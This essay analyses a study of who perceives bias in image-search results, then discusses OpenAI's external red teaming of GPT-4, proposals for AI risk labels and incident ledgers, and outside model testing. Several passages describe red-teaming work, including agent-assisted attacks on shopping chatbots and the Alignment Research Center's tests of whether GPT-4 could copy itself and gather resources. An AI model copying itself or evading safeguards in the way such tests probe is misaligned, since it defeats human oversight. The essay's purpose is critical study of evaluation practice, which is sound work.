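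For marginalized gender in the second set, the coefficient is 0.443, and exp(0.443) = 1.56. This figure multiplies the odds of seeing harm, not the share of people who saw it. Among participants whose gender was not marginalized, 23.5% rated the wedding or couple pictures at least somewhat harmful, which is odds of 0.235 / 0.765 = 0.31. Multiplying by 1.56 gives odds of 0.48, or a chance of about 32%. The actual share among people of marginalized genders was higher, at 41.6%. The two groups may also differ in ways the model counts separately, such as their experience of discrimination, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

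The odds ratios below come from the paper's coefficients. The first differs slightly from the published value of 1.89, because exp(0.653) is 1.92.

| Characteristic | Set 1: professors, doctors | Set 2: weddings, couples | Set 3: babies, CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized gender | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| Marginalized sexual orientation | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Marginalized race | 0.90 (not significant) | 0.80 | 0.98 (not significant) |
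| Friends or family of marginalized gender | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Friends or family of marginalized sexual orientation | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.28 |

The ratio for sexual orientation is highest for the pictures that left out gay couples, which fits the idea that lived experience helps people recognize a harm. The gender results are harder to explain this way, because people of marginalized genders gave higher ratings in every set, even to wedding pictures, which presumably showed plenty of women. They may be readier to see harm of any kind. The ratings of flowers and trees could have helped show whether some people simply choose higher numbers, but the three regressions don't use them.

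The result for race surprised the authors, who speculate that media coverage has made people of all races alert to racial bias. The study's design may also explain it, because a single variable covers every marginalized race, and a strong reaction from one group could disappear in the average. The set about race also mixes white babies with white male CEOs, who could equally prompt a complaint about gender. Controlling for discrimination could have hidden an effect of race, but this isn't the main reason, because the raw percentages show no such effect either. In the third set, 62.9% of people from marginalized races saw at least some harm, compared with 66.2% of everyone else.

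People who had experienced more discrimination gave higher ratings in all three sets, with coefficients of 0.231, 0.389 and 0.245. Two of the printed confidence intervals must contain an error, because an estimate should be near the middle of its interval. The interval for 0.389, for example, runs from 0.208 to 0.409. All three intervals are above zero, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Self-rated familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

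The team also read 324 of the written explanations, a third of them from people who had seen no harm. Of these 108 people, 47 judged the search engine purely as a technical tool. They said it had returned what the user asked for, and anyone who wanted something else could change the search term. Another 31 thought the pictures were diverse enough, often because they showed several races. One of them noticed that straight couples dominated the wedding pictures but still saw no harm, because the couples were of different races. Ten said the results reflected society as it is. Among participants who did see harm, the most common objection was that the pictures erased people who exist, such as Black and female CEOs. Some participants thought this representational harm could become an allocative one if girls concluded that they couldn't be doctors.

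### Rating a harm and finding one

These explanations show a problem with how the authors interpret the ratings. Their hypotheses are about who is more likely to "detect" bias, but participants rated only how harmful the bias was, on a scale that already labeled the results as biased. Someone who gave a low rating may have noticed the pattern and judged it harmless.

Rating an example is also a different task from finding one. The participants in DeVos and colleagues' study had to think of a search before they could see a problem in the results. A person who rates a page of white babies as totally harmful might never have thought to search for babies. The experiment is good evidence about who takes a known bias seriously, which matters when a company decides which reports to act on, but it gives little direct evidence about who would find a new one.

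Kingsley and colleagues nevertheless use it to recommend that developers give priority to marginalized users but also recruit "allies" to share the work, because the burden of looking at offensive output often falls on the people it offends. The potential allies they name are people who have experienced discrimination, understand societal bias, or have seen media coverage of societal or algorithmic bias.

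Much of this list is doubtful. People who often experience discrimination are likely to belong to marginalized groups themselves, so recruiting them may not spare anyone. The paper's claim that awareness of societal bias raises ratings holds only in comparison with people who said they were "not aware at all". Above that level, ratings don't rise with awareness. In the third set, the coefficient is 2.428 for people who were "not very aware" and 1.619 for those who were "very aware". In the first set, the corresponding coefficients are 1.395 and 0.599, and in the second, all the levels are close together. The confidence intervals are wide, which suggests that few people chose "not aware at all", so even that comparison is uncertain. Media coverage has no consistent effect either. People who saw coverage of societal bias every week gave significantly higher ratings in two sets, but those who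 saw it every day did not in any.

This list omits friends and relatives of marginalized people, although they have better support in the data, with higher ratings in all three sets for gender and sexual orientation. However, nearly everyone has a female friend or relative, so a participant who answered "no" may not think of women as marginalized. The question could be measuring opinions as much as relationships.

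Later studies by Kingsley's collaborators do not settle whether allies make good auditors. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues asked 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. The team included three of Kingsley's co-authors, Wesley Deng, Hong and Eslami. The teenagers' hobbies, identities and knowledge of trends shaped what they tested, which supports recruiting a variety of people. After a 15-minute lesson on AI and bias, they had better-developed ideas about what to test, so perhaps developers can train allies as well as find them. But the teenagers had also just practiced auditing, and the study had no comparison group without the lesson, so the practice may explain some of the improvement.

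In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), including Deng, Holstein, Hong and Eslami, gave part of the auditing work to AI agents. The design draws on the 2023 study's account of how users divide an audit. Seventy-one people tested shopping chatbots with and without the agents, which suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate of the attacks was 4.0% without the agents and 14.2% with them. However, the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, which is worrying when the main reason to involve people is their judgment of what counts as harm. The study doesn't test whether allies can stand in for marginalized users.

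*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that audits built on users' reports of bad experiences can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a chatbot that adapts to them. An ally looking at someone else's screenshot seems even less likely to notice these harms.

The closest support for Kingsley's advice comes from outside her circle, in workshops that Zhao and colleagues held with 22 teachers in Hawai'i. Most of the teachers found an example about pineapple picking offensive, but some saw no bias in it, so even people in the same schools disagreed about what was harmful. Like Kingsley, the researchers worry about overburdening marginalized people, and they want to give allies a way to take part. But they would give the most weight to the people closest to the culture and start newcomers on simpler tasks. In their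 proposed tool, a newcomer could flag a suspicious answer for a more experienced community member to review.

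## Testing GPT-4 and the proposal for risk labels

OpenAI relied on specialists instead of ordinary users to test GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the model's risks. More than 50 experts took part. OpenAI sought experts mainly in 13 fields, including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and Kingsley's two fields, economics and human-computer interaction.

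Murgia reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. That makes 500 to 2,000 hours for 50 people, but the true total was probably higher because at least one tester did far more. Nathan Labenz, who co-founded a video-editing company, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that OpenAI had invited him as a customer and that he tested the model full-time for two months.

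OpenAI began with a guess about where the risks were highest, had experts test those areas, and repeated the process as it added safeguards. It used the results to help decide which automatic tests to build, and added some of the testers' prompts to the training data. In one part of the training, a classifier built on GPT-4 graded GPT-4's answers to prompts against a written rubric, for instance on whether an answer was a proper refusal. The grade became part of the reward that shaped the model's later answers.

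At launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure reflects everything OpenAI changed, so it doesn't show how much the outside experts contributed. Lauren Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the model's answers became considerably safer during the testing. Roya Pakzad, who tested it in English and Farsi, still found overt stereotypes in later versions, and found more invented names and events in Farsi than in English.

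OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers had introduced biases. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and had advanced education or industry experience, and Murgia reported that only one was African. OpenAI thought the group's makeup had probably affected how testers interpreted risks, and had favored the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about. It counted lived experience as a form of expertise, but recruiting researchers and professionals is a poor way to find people with no other kind.

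### Kingsley's part

OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name in the card, including Kingsley, and says that taking part does not mean endorsing its policies or its plans for releasing the model. Murgia lists her as a specialist in online labor markets and the impact of technology on work. Kingsley does not appear to have published an account of what she tested or found, and neither OpenAI nor Murgia says why the company invited her.

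Kingsley's earlier research fits at least two of the card's topics. One is economic impacts. In that section, OpenAI cites other people's research to warn that GPT-4 may displace workers, including in jobs that take years of training, such as legal services, and may push wages down because the model is cheap. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT could entrench established firms by giving everyone the same answer, for example when people ask for the best bagel place in New York. It reports no tests in this section, but it describes what individual testers did in the sections on cybersecurity and chemistry.

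Economic harm is also harder to test this way. A tester can see within minutes whether a model answers a dangerous question, but job losses depend on what thousands of employers do with the model over years. OpenAI ended the card by asking for more research on economic impacts.

The other topic is bias, where OpenAI distinguishes between representational and allocative harm, as Kingsley's field does. OpenAI found that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes but didn't say which testers had shown this. In a footnote, it notes that a filter may treat a harmless love story as unsafe because the characters are queer. Kingsley had studied this problem on YouTube, but OpenAI credits the example to other researchers, so it isn't evidence of her influence.

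Kingsley also worked on at least one later model, GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024, lists her among the testers, and Ciel Qi is the only other person on both that list and GPT-4's. The group was much broader by then, with more than 100 testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI. OpenAI again doesn't connect any finding to Kingsley, and it still lists economic impacts among the areas that need more work.

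OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) and *DALL·E 3 System Card* don't name Kingsley in their lists for those two 2023 models. This doesn't prove she had no part in either, since the GPT-4 list leaves out some of the experts.

### What a risk label would need

Kingsley told Murgia that the best solution was to advertise the harms and risks of AI clearly, "like a nutrition label". She said the point was to have a framework and know "what the frequent problems are", so that there is a safety valve, and that this is why "the work is never done". She doesn't say in the article who would write the label or what would be on it.

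GPT-4 already had a risk disclosure of sorts, but it ran to about 30 pages before the references. A shopper can read a nutrition label in seconds and compare two products because every producer reports the same things in the same units. An AI label would need similar agreement on categories and measurements, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

Some categories of harm are easier to agree on than others. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) includes a table that grades harms such as physical injury, psychological harm and loss of intellectual property by severity. Loss of life appears at both medium and high severity, so a label would need a clear rule for telling the levels apart. *Organization Matters* (2025) distinguishes "consentive" risks, which are well defined, from "dissentive" ones, which are not, and examines how red teamers deal with conflicting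 definitions of harm when they have too little guidance. Bias is probably disputed, because people in Kingsley's own experiment rated the same pictures so differently.

Measurement is where the analogy with food is weakest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. A label could easily print that number. But the sugar in a biscuit is the same whoever eats it, while a model's failure rate depends on what people ask:

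overall failure rate = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

Here each *p* is the share of questions of one kind, and each *h* is how often the model fails on that kind. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of everyday questions and 5% of medical ones. If 1% of a person's questions are medical, the overall rate is about 0.15%. On a health website where half the questions are medical, the same model's rate is 2.55%, about 17 times as high. A useful label would therefore need to give separate rates for different uses and list the uses nobody has tested.

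Paul Röttger, another GPT-4 tester, said it is very difficult to predict how people will use these models (Smith, 2023, *'The risk surface is massive'*). *Reality Check* (2025) points out that some failures appear only after several exchanges with a model. A test made of single questions would miss them.

Red teaming alone can't supply the rates either. Testers look for failures, so the share of their attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will run into one. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, similarly separates red teaming from safety benchmarking and warns that harms such as bias are hard to measure. It would be sensible for red teamers to find the kinds of failure and for standard tests to measure how common each one is. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-4, when it used the experts'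 results to choose its automatic tests. Feffer and colleagues also suggest that developers ask which risks a red-teaming exercise might have missed, and the answer would be useful on any label.

Updates also complicate labeling. A food company prints a new label when it changes the recipe, but an AI product can change without a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the name for a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behavior, and smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Two people using GPT-5 could get answers from different models, so one set of numbers for "GPT-5" could mislead both of them.

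OpenAI now marks its card for two older models, o3 and o4-mini, as out of date and directs readers to the current card. This is a reasonable way to retire a label, although the card is dated March 1, 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released those models. Bullwinkel and colleagues end their lessons much as Kingsley did, by warning that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

### A ledger of incidents

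In the same article, Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes, proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models. She based the idea on the systems for reporting cyberattacks and consumer fraud, and argued for it on the grounds that AI systems behave differently once people are using them.

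A label informs people before they use a product, while a ledger records what went wrong afterwards. The ledger therefore works better for unexpected uses, because nobody has to predict the failure. But it can't easily show how risky a model is. A model with ten times as many users may have ten times as many reports without being any worse, and turning reports into a rate requires usage figures that the developer holds.

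A ledger also misses harms that the victims don't notice, such as when Facebook leaves them out of a job ad's audience or an AI hiring tool ranks them last. Audits like Kingsley's would still be needed to find those cases. The two proposals work best together, with incidents from the ledger used to add new lines to the label.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But the public gets only an anonymized summary. The law is also about severe events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, so it would not cover most of the fraud and everyday harm that Frase's comparison suggests.

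### Disclosure and outside testing since GPT-4

OpenAI has kept publishing system cards, but not for every model. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, then tested the model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI earns money by finding such faults, so its figure deserves some caution, but companies deciding whether to switch to GPT-4.1 had no OpenAI report to compare it with.

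The closest thing to a standard label may be the reports of outside assessors who ask every developer the same questions. One question in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, is how the company acquired its training data. The assessors found some methods described in OpenAI's card but couldn't tell exactly which ones the company had used. A fixed list of questions at least makes such a gap visible, when it might go unnoticed if the developer chose its own topics.

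Outside testing now relies more on organizations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named its evaluators as the US and UK government AI institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide what to include. Another company in the survey preferred not to name its evaluators. OpenAI has also worked with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users.

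Critics doubt that this amounts to independent oversight. Sherwood News, which interviewed four people who had tested GPT models, compared red teaming to a US government agency's car crash tests, but noted that no federal law governed AI red teaming. President Biden's order on AI safety told developers to share red-team results with the government, but it has since been rescinded. OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers, paid many of them and decided which findings to publish.

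*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that red teaming also serves to reassure the public, governments and investors, and that companies have strong financial reasons to want that reassurance. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI list greater public trust among the benefits, alongside finding new risks and testing safeguards. Trust is a fair goal if the testing earns it, but outsiders can judge whether it does only if they know what the testers were able to examine.

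The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, had limited access to the model. It never had the final version and couldn't further train the versions it had. OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgment would require both the final version and further training.

For gpt-oss, a later release, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst possible misuse rather than run their own experiments. It argued that few outsiders have the infrastructure or expertise for experiments on that scale. This is plausible, but it means the assessors mostly checked OpenAI's reasoning and had to take the experiments on trust. OpenAI did publish which of their suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. It gave no such account for the GPT-4 testers, so if Kingsley recommended changes to the model, outsiders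 can't tell whether OpenAI made them.
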